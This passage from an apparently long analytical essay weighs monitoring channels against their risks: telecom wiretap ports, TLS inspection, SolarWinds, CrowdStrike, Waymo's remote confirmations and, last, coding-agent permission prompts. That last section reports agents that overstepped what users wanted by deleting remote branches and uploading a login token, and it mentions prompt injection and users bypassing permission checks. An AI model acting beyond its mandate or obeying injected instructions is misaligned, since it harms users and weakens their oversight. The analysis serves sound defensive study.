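If better security cut each carrier's risk to 0.1%, the chance of at least one breach would fall to about 10% a year, but it would still reach 63% over ten years. The researchers are probably right that some breach will happen eventually, but a tenfold improvement is still worth having. The risks are not independent, because one group can use the same flaw against several carriers. Breaches would therefore happen less often but affect more carriers at once.

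Law enforcement's main reply is that encryption destroys evidence. The FBI has argued for more than a decade that companies cannot carry out searches that courts have approved, because they don't hold the keys. A wiretap can be hard to replace, since some apps that CISA recommends can delete messages automatically, and police who seize a phone later may find nothing on it. Police can still use informants, hack the phone or study records of who contacted whom. How much evidence they lose is hard to measure, because no one can tell from a failed wiretap whether investigators solved the case another way.

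Other defenders of access want to secure it better. John Ackerly, a former White House technology official who now runs a data security company, told Nextgov that most wiretap requests "are trying to keep us safe" and called for clear, strict security standards. Salt Typhoon exploited avoidable weaknesses, which supports his call for standards. Abolishing CALEA would also protect ordinary calls less than its critics suggest. Mobile networks encrypt the radio link but not a call's path through the carrier's core, so an intruder who controls a switch might be able to listen without a wiretap port.

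Encrypted messages are different because no readable copy exists between the two phones, so access would mean creating a new weakness. In 2018, two officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ suggested that a messaging company could secretly add the police to a conversation as an extra participant. The encryption would remain intact, but the app would have to hide the extra participant from its users. An intruder who took over the company's servers might also be able to add one. Companies that decrypt their own traffic to inspect it create a similar target. The researchers' case is therefore much stronger against new access to encrypted apps than against the existing wiretap ports.

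Help Net Security's *CISA* says that the FBI, like CISA, advised Americans to use end-to-end encryption after the Salt Typhoon breaches. However, the FBI prefers what it calls "responsibly managed encryption", in which the company keeps some way to produce readable messages for a court. The company cannot do this with true end-to-end encryption, a difference that is easy to miss in news reports.

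Britain has pressed hard for access to encrypted data. In early 2025, the government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. In August, US officials said Britain had dropped the demand, but by October news outlets had reported a new order limited to British users' data. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also lets the regulator, Ofcom, require companies to scan private messages for child abuse material, though ministers said Ofcom would not use this power until such scanning was technically feasible.

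The European Commission proposed compulsory message scanning in 2022, a plan opponents call "Chat Control". In November 2025, the EU's member governments adopted a negotiating position that would leave scanning voluntary. To scan end-to-end encrypted messages, an app would have to check them on the phone before encrypting them. This would need no port in the network, but the app would check everyone's messages, while a wiretap covers one person named in a court order.

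### US security rules in late 2026

On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC tried to use CALEA to make carriers improve their security. Section 105 requires carriers to ensure that interceptions happen only with lawful authority. The FCC reasoned that they must therefore keep out hackers as well as unauthorised investigators. It said carriers had to protect their whole networks, because a hacker can enter through an office computer and work across to a switch. It listed basic steps such as changing default passwords, fixing known flaws and requiring a second form of identification at login. It also proposed rules that would have required carriers and other communications companies to adopt formal security plans.

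Three trade groups, USTelecom, CTIA and NCTA, asked the FCC to reconsider, and in November 2025 it voted 2–1 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. The majority said that section 105 covers only live interception within a carrier's "switching premises", not stored data or the rest of its network. It also called the ruling too vague and said that the FCC could enforce CALEA only through formal rules. It added that carriers had already agreed to fix flaws faster, tighten access and share more information about threats. The trade groups welcomed the vote in their *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), saying that carriers needed to stay agile.

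The majority had a reasonable legal argument, since the statute contains the words "switching premises." Its case for relying on cooperation was weaker, because carriers were already working with the government voluntarily before Salt Typhoon. Commissioner Anna Gomez wrote in her dissent that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-sponsored hackers.

GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in July that the FCC should have submitted its withdrawal of the January 2025 requirements to Congress as a new rule (*Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). This could let Congress vote on overturning the withdrawal, but the decision did not itself restore the requirements.

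In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill for voluntary security practices, with an optional certificate for carriers that pass an independent assessment. A certificate could help careful carriers attract customers, but a carrier that ignored the practices would face no penalty. The bill may not pass, even with support from both parties. Johnson (2026), in *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*, reported on November 18 that the future of several bipartisan cybersecurity bills was uncertain after Democrats boycotted a meeting of the Senate Commerce Committee.

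## Security monitoring inside company networks

Companies monitor their own networks to catch intruders and dishonest employees. Unlike telephone carriers, which the law requires to build wiretap ports, they do this mostly by choice and get much of the benefit themselves. The monitoring needs deep access. A device that looks for stolen customer records has to read encrypted traffic, and a program that stops malicious software has to see every other program as it starts. Anyone who takes over the monitor gets that access too, and a fault in the monitor can bring down the machines it protects.

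In 2018, a new version of the web's main encryption protocol left out a feature that companies used to read their own traffic. In 2020, Russian spies entered US government networks through updates to a network-monitoring product. In 2024, a faulty update to a security program crashed about 8.5 million computers. Most customers seem to have kept both products after the makers fixed them.

### Reading traffic with a stored key

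Web browsers and servers encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), using a secret they agree on at the start of the connection. Older versions of TLS allowed RSA key exchange, in which the browser generates the secret, encrypts it with the server's public key and sends it to the server. Decrypting the secret requires the server's private key, which a company may use for years.

A company holds its own servers' private keys, so it could copy them to a monitoring device and send the device a duplicate of the network traffic. The device used the keys to work out the secret for each connection and read the contents. Engineers call this passive or out-of-band decryption. Because the device handled only a duplicate, it did not delay the real traffic, which kept flowing even if the device broke down.

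A thief with the private key can do the same thing. Somebody who had recorded three years of a bank's encrypted traffic and then stole the key could read all of it. TLS 1.3 prevents this with a method called ephemeral Diffie–Hellman. In a simple version, the browser picks a random number a, the server picks a random number b, and both start from a public number g. The browser sends gᵃ and the server sends gᵇ, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime. Each side can then compute the same secret:

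(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ

An eavesdropper sees gᵃ and gᵇ but has no practical way to work out a or b. Both sides delete their numbers afterwards. The server's long-term key only proves its identity, so a thief who steals it later can't read old recordings. This property, called forward secrecy, also means the company has no stored key that its monitoring device could use to decrypt the traffic.

The TLS working group of the IETF, the standards body that had refused to build wiretapping into its protocols, removed RSA key exchange from its draft in mid-2014. The security firm Rapid7 (2016) thought this did "fantastic things" for connection security but severely damaged authorised monitoring.

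### The banks' objection

In September 2016, Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a financial industry trade group, wrote to the working group to object on behalf of about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. Almost all of them used TLS internally. They decrypted the traffic to find malware and fraud, stop data leaks, and trace failed transactions through several layers of equipment. The law also required them to keep readable copies of what brokers and certain other employees wrote, including instant messages.

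Kennedy described three alternatives and their drawbacks. A company could put a monitoring program on every computer, but it would have to keep thousands of them running, and a dishonest broker could tamper with the one on his own machine. It could save the temporary key for each connection, but a busy server creates huge numbers of them and nobody knows in advance which will matter. Or it could place a "man in the middle", a device that decrypts each connection and encrypts it again. This would slow traffic wherever the company needed to inspect it, and a broken device could stop it. He asked the group to delay the standard until someone found a workable replacement.

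Kenny (2016) began his reply with "no", writing that the group was trying to build a more secure internet and that RSA key exchange had disappeared about a dozen drafts earlier. Eric Rescorla, the standard's editor, was more accommodating. In *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (Ekr, 2016), he asked BITS to describe what it needed without assuming a particular protocol. BITS had just told the group that it was not asking for RSA key exchange to return, although Rapid7 later summarised Kennedy's letter as a request to bring it back.

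In 2018, when TLS 1.3 was nearly finished, Russ Housley, a former IETF chair who was advising financial firms, warned that it would disable intrusion-detection systems that relied on passive decryption (Intellectual Property Watch, 2018). The IETF published the standard that August without an exception for company networks.

The banks were right that they would lose a useful and cheap way to monitor their networks. But they could keep using TLS 1.2 internally for some time, and Kennedy expected the pressure to upgrade to come "eventually". They could also record data on their own servers, which have to decrypt it anyway. Kennedy's point about dishonest employees applies much more to a broker's laptop than to a server in a locked room. The working group was writing one protocol for the whole internet, and the banks' convenience was a weak reason to let anyone who stole a server's key decrypt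 its past traffic.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a rival version in late 2018 called Enterprise TLS, which it later renamed Enterprise Transport Security. The server uses the same b for many connections and shares it with the monitoring device, which can then take gᵃ from the traffic and compute the secret. An ordinary TLS 1.3 browser can connect unchanged. This restores passive decryption along with its weakness, since a thief who steals b can read every connection made with it. Changing b every week would limit the loss to a week of traffic, but a company that wants to investigate older recordings has to keep the old values, and a thief might take them all at once.

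### How inspection products weakened connections

Many companies already used the man-in-the-middle method for employees' connections to outside websites. An inspection device, or an antivirus program on the computer, poses as the website and opens its own connection to the real site. The browser accepts this because an administrator or the antivirus installer has added a certificate that makes it trust the certificates the product issues. CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* explains that the browser can check only its own connection to the product and has to rely on the product to check the connection to the site.

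*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) measured how often products intercepted connections and how secure the intercepted connections were. Every TLS connection starts with a message listing the encryption methods that the sender supports, and each browser has a characteristic list. If a connection was labeled as coming from Chrome but its list could not have come from Chrome, it had probably been intercepted. The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion connections in 2015 and 2016, at the servers that deliver Firefox updates, at a group of shopping sites, and at Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many other sites. They then graded the intercepted connections against the security the browser would have provided on its own. The last column of the table multiplies the other two.

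| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Intercepted connections made less secure | Share of all connections made less secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% | 3.9% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% | 2.0% |
| Cloudflare (US) | 10.9% | 54% | 5.9% |

Not all of this interception was security monitoring. Nearly half of the intercepted Firefox connections came from unidentified Android software, mostly on mobile networks, so the 97% figure is weak evidence about companies. The Cloudflare data were also messy because automated programs often pretend to be browsers. The interception rate there was 31% before the researchers removed suspicious traffic and kept only large US networks that served ordinary users.

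Network inspection devices made 62% of the connections they handled less secure, and 58% of their connections had severe weaknesses that could let an attacker also intercept them. In tests of 12 such devices in early 2016, 11 exposed connections to known attacks under their default settings. Two did not properly check a website's certificate, so an attacker could have impersonated the site without the employee's browser showing a warning. Of 20 antivirus and similar products for individual computers, 18 reduced security.

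The best device, made by Blue Coat, copied the browser's list of encryption methods without weakening it. Blue Coat's competitors could presumably have done the same, but they had little commercial reason to because neither the employee nor the browser could inspect the connection between the device and the server, and a buyer would have needed a laboratory test to discover the problem.

Durumeric and colleagues measured the damage to encryption but not how much malware the products caught, so their study can't settle whether inspection was worthwhile. It does show that *a*, the exposure to attack in the break-even condition, was much higher than most buyers probably assumed. The products are now a decade old, and later versions may be better. Still, the findings support Kennedy's doubts about this method. If banks bought devices like these for their internal traffic because they lost passive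 decryption, some banks may have ended up less secure than before.

### SolarWinds

A network-monitoring product needs access to nearly every part of a network, and one that also manages equipment often stores the administrators' passwords for that equipment. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold one such product, Orion. US government agencies used it widely to monitor network activity and manage devices, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022).

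Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service got into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. Its hackers tampered with the process that turns source code into a finished product, adding a hidden program, later named SUNBURST, just before the company packaged Orion for release. This meant they did not have to break into each customer separately. SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna (2021), told the Senate that the affected versions came out between March and June 2020. They carried the company's genuine digital signature, so a customer who checked the update would have found nothing wrong. Customers let the hackers in by following the usual advice to update promptly.

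Nobody announced the intrusion until December 2020, after the security firm FireEye had found hackers in its own systems. According to GAO, SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers had received a compromised update. Far fewer suffered a further attack. US investigators started from a worst case of 16,800 and narrowed it to fewer than 100 organisations outside government, according to the White House (2021). The hackers also got into the networks of nine federal agencies, according to House Oversight Democrats (2022). Together, these organisations and agencies make up at most about 0.6% of the customers who received the update.

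The hackers wanted intelligence, and each additional intrusion increased their risk of being noticed, so they chose only the valuable networks from the thousands the update had opened to them. The low percentage is therefore not evidence that the customers' defences worked. Criminals seeking ransom payments might have attacked many more.

On December 13, CISA (2020) ordered all federal civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off Orion immediately. This is one of the few clear cases of operators dropping a monitoring channel because of its attack surface. Agencies could then see less of their networks while they were searching them for spies, but continuing to run a monitor that the spies might control would have been worse.

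On January 6, 24 days after the order, CISA (2021) relaxed the ban. Agencies with no sign of further intrusion could rebuild or upgrade Orion if they accepted the risk and followed a set of hardening steps. The National Security Agency had examined the new version and confirmed that the malicious code was gone.

Most commercial customers stayed with SolarWinds. In the first quarter of 2021, 87% of those whose maintenance contracts were due renewed them, compared with more than 90% in earlier years, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Notches 87 Percent Customer Renewal Rate Despite Hack* (2021). The company had expected a rate in the low to mid 80s. In December, Ramakrishna told Fortune (2021) that renewals were almost back to normal, though revenue in the latest quarter was 1.9% lower than a year before. Some customers may have renewed without trusting the company again, because replacing a monitoring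 system across a large network is slow and expensive, but very few seem to have decided that they were better off without monitoring.

### CrowdStrike and the Windows kernel

CrowdStrike's Falcon monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. Like many such products, it runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the computer's memory, devices and programs. Ordinary programs run outside the kernel, in user mode. If one of them crashes, Windows can close it and keep running, but a serious fault in the kernel stops the whole computer.

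Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives several reasons why security companies accept that risk. Code in the kernel can monitor activity across the whole system and block a program before it runs. It can load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. It can also process heavy network traffic faster, and it is harder to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator rights.

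Attackers change their methods often, so CrowdStrike sends Falcon new detection rules as data files, without changing the program itself. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the failure. In February 2024, the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the part of Falcon that used these rules supplied only 20 values. The mistake did no harm at first because every early rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never looked for a value there. The company's tests missed the mistake because they also used rules that accepted anything in that field.

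On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in the 21st field. Falcon tried to read a value that didn't exist, read memory it should not have, and crashed Windows. The company's automatic checker had approved the rule because it was also designed for 21 values. Microsoft's certification tests had not caught the problem either, because they covered each new version of Falcon with the rule files that existed at the time, and this file came later.

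About 8.5 million machines crashed, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Some restarted and crashed repeatedly. Geller (2026), a reporter for Cybersecurity Dive, puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages. If it had stopped after sending the file to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But staging delays protection for the machines that get the update later, so a security company that competes on how quickly it responds to new attacks has a reason to skip it. Customers bear most of the loss if a rushed update goes wrong. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers decide when and where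 to install them. Microsoft has said it will require security companies to release updates gradually, which would remove much of the advantage of rushing.

Customers did not abandon Falcon in the short run. According to CrowdStrike, by July 29, ten days after the failure, about 99% as many Windows machines were running it as before, and the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Ten days is too short to show how many customers left when their contracts ended, but the figure suggests that most repaired their machines and resumed running Falcon, even though it had just crashed them.

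### Moving the monitor out of the kernel

A security company can reduce the danger without removing all its code from the kernel. In July 2024, Microsoft recommended that companies keep only a small component there, to collect data and block actions, and do everything else in user mode. That included interpreting new rules, which is where Falcon failed. With that design, the bad rule would probably have crashed a program that Windows could restart.

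Microsoft also began building a way to monitor Windows from outside the kernel, and met with security companies in September 2024. In *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change*, Neil Watkiss of the security company Sophos called the meeting an early discussion. A private preview followed the next summer, as SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) had reported it would. Microsoft released the finished platform for Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) explains that Windows now notifies security products of activity involving files, programs, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and internal system objects. The products can then block the activity, and they don't need their own kernel code for either task.

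Eight companies have announced products that use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release theirs by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI in the first half of 2027. Microsoft's Defender will be available as a preview in early 2027. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the move as partial. CrowdStrike's innovation chief, Alex Ionescu, said the platform would "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, so the company evidently doesn't plan to give up its kernel code yet.

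Microsoft competes with the companies that depend on this platform. If it had removed them from the kernel and left Defender inside, customers might have moved to Defender because it could monitor more. Cimpanu writes that Microsoft involved its rivals in the design partly to avoid accusations of favouritism. So far it has not forced anyone out, and each company can keep whatever kernel code it thinks gives it an advantage.

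Several experts told Geller in March 2026 what they expected the move to cost:

- Pavel Yosifovich, who teaches Windows internals, said that a kernel component can stop a new program before it does anything, while user-mode software hears about it only afterwards. A malicious program that runs very briefly might finish first.
- Jeff Tang, a security consultant, warned that a monitor in user mode has the same powers as the malware it is watching, so either one can try to shut the other down. Criminals already use tools that disable security software.
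- Tony Anscombe of ESET was concerned about speed, because each request to Windows takes longer from user mode. Customers who find their computers slower may start turning protections off.

With the November release, products can block activity through Windows, which addresses part of Yosifovich's objection. Windows can also protect a security program from other user-mode software, though attackers will look for ways around that protection. Anscombe's concern about speed will be hard to judge until the products are on sale and independent labs can compare them with the old versions.

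Some monitoring may also stay in the kernel. Microsoft's list of what its new platform covers does not mention network traffic, which many security companies collect through the kernel. Where its kernel drivers don't work, Trend Micro (2026) offers firewall and intrusion-prevention features in user mode, and describes these versions as "basic detection functions". That product does not use Microsoft's platform, so it is only a rough guide to what companies would lose by moving to user mode on Windows.

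Anscombe expects simpler functions to move out of the kernel first and difficult ones to stay there for years. Geller suggests that insurers might speed up the move by charging less to companies whose security software can fail without stopping the whole computer. The discount would give customers a reason to accept slightly slower monitoring, and security companies a reason to offer it.

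## Robotaxis waiting for remote confirmation

A driverless taxi that asks a person to confirm what its sensors show has to stand in the road until the answer comes, whereas most security monitors let a computer keep working while they watch it. The taxi's wait is usually short. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and many cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sent requests at about the same time. Some blocked streets while they waited. Waymo then changed its software so that its cars would ask less often in a blackout.

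### Remote drivers and remote assistants

A remote driver steers and brakes a car over a radio link. In a driverless car, onboard software does the driving, and people elsewhere only advise it. California law distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, while a remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal when it meets a situation it can't manage.

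Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests from the car's software. When a car reaches a junction where the traffic lights are off, the software is designed to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and takes turns. But a light can also look dark because a truck is hiding it, so the software sometimes sends an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The car then drives itself across.

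This is an inline check by a human, but it happens only when the car's software requests it. The assistant can therefore catch only the mistakes that the software has already flagged as possible.

### The blackout of December 20

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025). Waymo (2026) gave its timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Some traffic lights were dark by noon, and Waymo's cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for remote confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions until a remote assistant replied. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

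Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and attributes the backlog to a "concentrated spike" in requests. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo pointed out that ordinary traffic jams caused some of these stops, so the total overstates how often cars were waiting for an assistant. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car. It also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

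*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Firefighters also had to move a Waymo at the burning substation. They had arrived there at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably doesn't explain every blocked street.

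Emergency dispatchers had to wait too. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had some warning of this problem. During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. The mayor had to contact the company in both emergencies.

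Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) offers a different explanation for the stalled cars, reporting that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. It describes the danger as robotaxis losing contact with their remote staff. Waymo's accounts don't mention lost connections. Lost connections and a queue for remote staff may both have occurred. They need different remedies, since hiring more staff would shorten the queue but wouldn't help a car without a signal.

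### How the queue grows

An example with invented numbers shows how a system that works every day can fail within minutes. Ten assistants can each handle one request a minute, so together they can handle ten. On an ordinary day, five requests arrive each minute. If requests arrive at random and answer times vary around the average, as queueing theory typically assumes, only about 4% of cars have to wait for an assistant, and those cars wait 12 seconds on average.

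Now suppose that the lights go out and 30 requests a minute arrive for 20 minutes:

30 × 20 = 600 requests arrive

10 × 20 = 200 requests get an answer

600 − 200 = 400 requests are still waiting

The assistants need another 40 minutes to clear the queue of 400, so the last car waits about that long. The surge was only six times the normal rate, but it raised the typical wait from nothing to 20 minutes.

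Ten assistants are enough on ordinary days because the cars need help at different times. During a blackout, all the cars need help with the same question at once, so the assistants could fall behind even if they were perfectly attentive. This example therefore doesn't involve approval fatigue, which is a danger for people who approve coding agents' requests all day.

The company could double its staff to 20, which would cut the longest wait from 40 minutes to 10. Halving the number of requests would do the same, and the company wouldn't have to pay ten more people who had little to do on most days. It could also program each car to stop waiting after two minutes and treat the junction as a four-way stop. But once the backlog had built up, two-thirds of the cars would cross without an answer, in the conditions the company created the check for.

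The problem is worse on real streets than in the example, because a waiting car blocks others. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking other robotaxis. Answering the second car in a line doesn't help until the first one moves, so assistants might have to answer the cars in a particular order.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Even if all 70 had been on duty and handling no other city, each would have had about 12 cars in the blackout area. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on people in the Philippines during a local emergency. Distance was probably a minor problem, though, since a signal crosses the Pacific in a fraction of a second and cars waited minutes in the queue. Waymo declined to tell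 the supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car or when it would have more.

### Excess caution or a missing safeguard

On December 23, three days after the blackout, Waymo announced that it was changing its confirmation rules, which had worked in smaller outages. It said it had introduced the rules "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Cars would receive information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively".

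By late January, Waymo could mark a whole region as blacked out, so its cars sent fewer requests. It had also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the invented example, a company that noticed the surge and stopped it after five minutes would have 100 cars waiting instead of 400, and the last car would wait ten minutes. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

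Someone at Waymo can still judge whether there is a blackout, but only once for a whole region instead of at every junction. This removes most of the queue, but one mistake can then affect every car in the region, and nobody checks the individual junctions. Police officers directed traffic at some junctions on December 20, and a car that treated one of these as a four-way stop could drive into traffic that an officer had just waved through. Waymo's software may recognise officers' signals, but knowing that the power is out doesn't help it do so.

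One reading of the change is that the confirmations were overly cautious. Four-way stops follow a simple rule, and Waymo had far more driving experience by 2025 than when it introduced the check. Waiting was also dangerous, as the delayed ambulance showed. Another reading is that Waymo cut a safeguard when it became inconvenient. The company kept the check while its fleet grew, then dropped part of it within days of an embarrassing failure and gave its scale as the reason.

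Waymo was also under competitive pressure. Elon Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis were "unaffected" by the power cut, according to Fortune (2025). At the time, Tesla's cars in San Francisco had a person in the driver's seat who could make decisions without waiting in a queue.

The most useful evidence would be how often an assistant rejected what a car's software proposed, but neither Waymo's announcement nor its filing gives this number. If that never happened in thousands of requests, the check was a waste of time, whereas a rate of one in a hundred would mean the assistants were preventing many bad decisions. The 7,000 crossings are a poor substitute because they took place under the old rules and assistants had approved an unknown share of them. Even 7,000 crossings without a crash would rule out only crash rates above roughly one in 2,300 (at 95% confidence), and a rate just below that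 would still be terrible for a junction.

Dropping the check in a marked blackout was still probably right. Much of the harm from delay, *d* in the break-even condition, fell on people outside the company, including whoever was waiting for that ambulance. An operator that counts only its own losses might therefore keep such a check too long. The case for fewer confirmations elsewhere is weaker, because a car that requests confirmation at an unusual junction on an ordinary evening gets a quick answer and holds up few people.

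### Two later failures

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco's Presidio park. Some ran out of power and needed towing, and one drove over a lit firework with passengers inside, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The incident shows that many Waymo cars could still fail at once, but crowds and congestion caused it, so it is weak evidence of how the cars handle dark traffic lights.

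The second failure is more worrying for anyone who wants cars to request remote confirmation less often. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already reported more than a dozen similar incursions in June, and that it has now stopped driverless freeway rides in every market.

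These cars went ahead when they should have stopped, a kind of mistake that a confirmation could prevent. But Potter does not link the incursions to the December change, either himself or in his account of the DMV's reasons. I also can't tell whether the software registered any uncertainty about the closures. If it didn't, the cars would not have requested help under the old rules either. The incursions do show that Waymo's software can misread a road that people have temporarily changed, and a junction in a blackout is also temporarily changed. A direct test would require another large blackout and a count of both stalled cars and mistakes at dark junctions.

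### What officials asked for and what the rules cover

San Francisco can't regulate robotaxis itself, so it asked the state to act. It wanted companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test them in exercises with city agencies, and disclose the number, length and location of their cars' stops. Mahmood asked for a staff that could expand quickly in an emergency. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued that the state should regulate how companies use remote assistance.

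Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking. It also opposed a standard for how fast staff must answer passengers, arguing that staffing and response times may change as fleets grow. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had at first refused to disclose its stoppage figures. Waymo released the totals three weeks after refusing.

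The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. It had formally proposed them a year earlier, so they were not mainly a response to the blackout. Remote assistants now need training and a driving licence, which may be foreign. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. If emergency officials close off an area, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size or where it operates, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

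The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone, but it applies to people calling the company. Neither the DMV's announcement nor the Assembly's overview mentions a limit on how long a car may wait for an assistant. The two-minute rule may indirectly push companies to shorten these waits, because a car waiting for confirmation can't easily leave a closed area.

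In July, after the fireworks gridlock, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for standards that cover extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The blackout has not led the state to stop Waymo's growth. In August, the company said it had approval to expand in Los Angeles and the Bay Area and to start service in Sacramento and San Diego, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*.

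Companies must now report "immobilizations" to the DMV, including how long each one lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. But a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits half an hour for an assistant and then drives on does not count, so more than 96% of the stops that Waymo recorded during the blackout would not have appeared in these reports. The CPUC collects data on every stop of two minutes or more that needs outside help, but Waymo claims that its regular reports are confidential. San Francisco has asked the commission to reject that claim.

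## Permission prompts in coding agents

People who use coding agents get permission requests all day, and nearly all are harmless. Many users approve them without much thought or turn them off. Waymo's remote assistants had a different problem, falling behind because many cars needed help at once. In August 2026, Anthropic responded to the problem with coding agents by making an automated check the default in Claude Code. There is fairly strong evidence that this check does better than users on obviously dangerous commands, but the evidence is much weaker for ambiguous ones.

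### Why coding agents ask

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and run commands. When a user asks it to fix a bug, for example, the model chooses a step, such as opening a file or running a test, and uses the result to choose the next one. One task can take hundreds of steps.

The agent often has the same access to the computer as its user, so a mistaken command can do damage immediately. Anthropic logs such incidents among its own staff. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a remote copy of the code. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In both cases the model was trying to finish the task and went further than the user wanted. Outsiders can also cause damage through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent will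 read.

Reviewing an agent's finished code does not catch every problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code. A reviewer could approve a good bug fix without learning that the agent had deleted somebody's files while making it. Claude Code therefore started with an inline check, asking the user before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

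Permission prompts add little delay while the user is watching, but they make long unattended tasks impractical, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged. For example, an agent might need one approval for each minute of work. An hour's work would then take 65 minutes if the user answered each prompt in five seconds, but 30 hours if the user checked the screen only every half hour.

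Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most commercial products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever is in the script, so even a careful user learns almost nothing from the prompt about what will happen.

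### How users get around the prompts

The easiest way to deal with permission prompts is to approve them all. Anthropic's users approve 97% of them, but only 61% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. This suggests that people push back when they have a real choice to make. The gap probably overstates the difference in care, though, because a user may reject a plan simply to get a better one, while a command that runs the tests leaves little to improve.

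Users can also stop the prompts from appearing. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written their own rules to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let any Python program run. A Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, so such a rule lets the agent do nearly anything.

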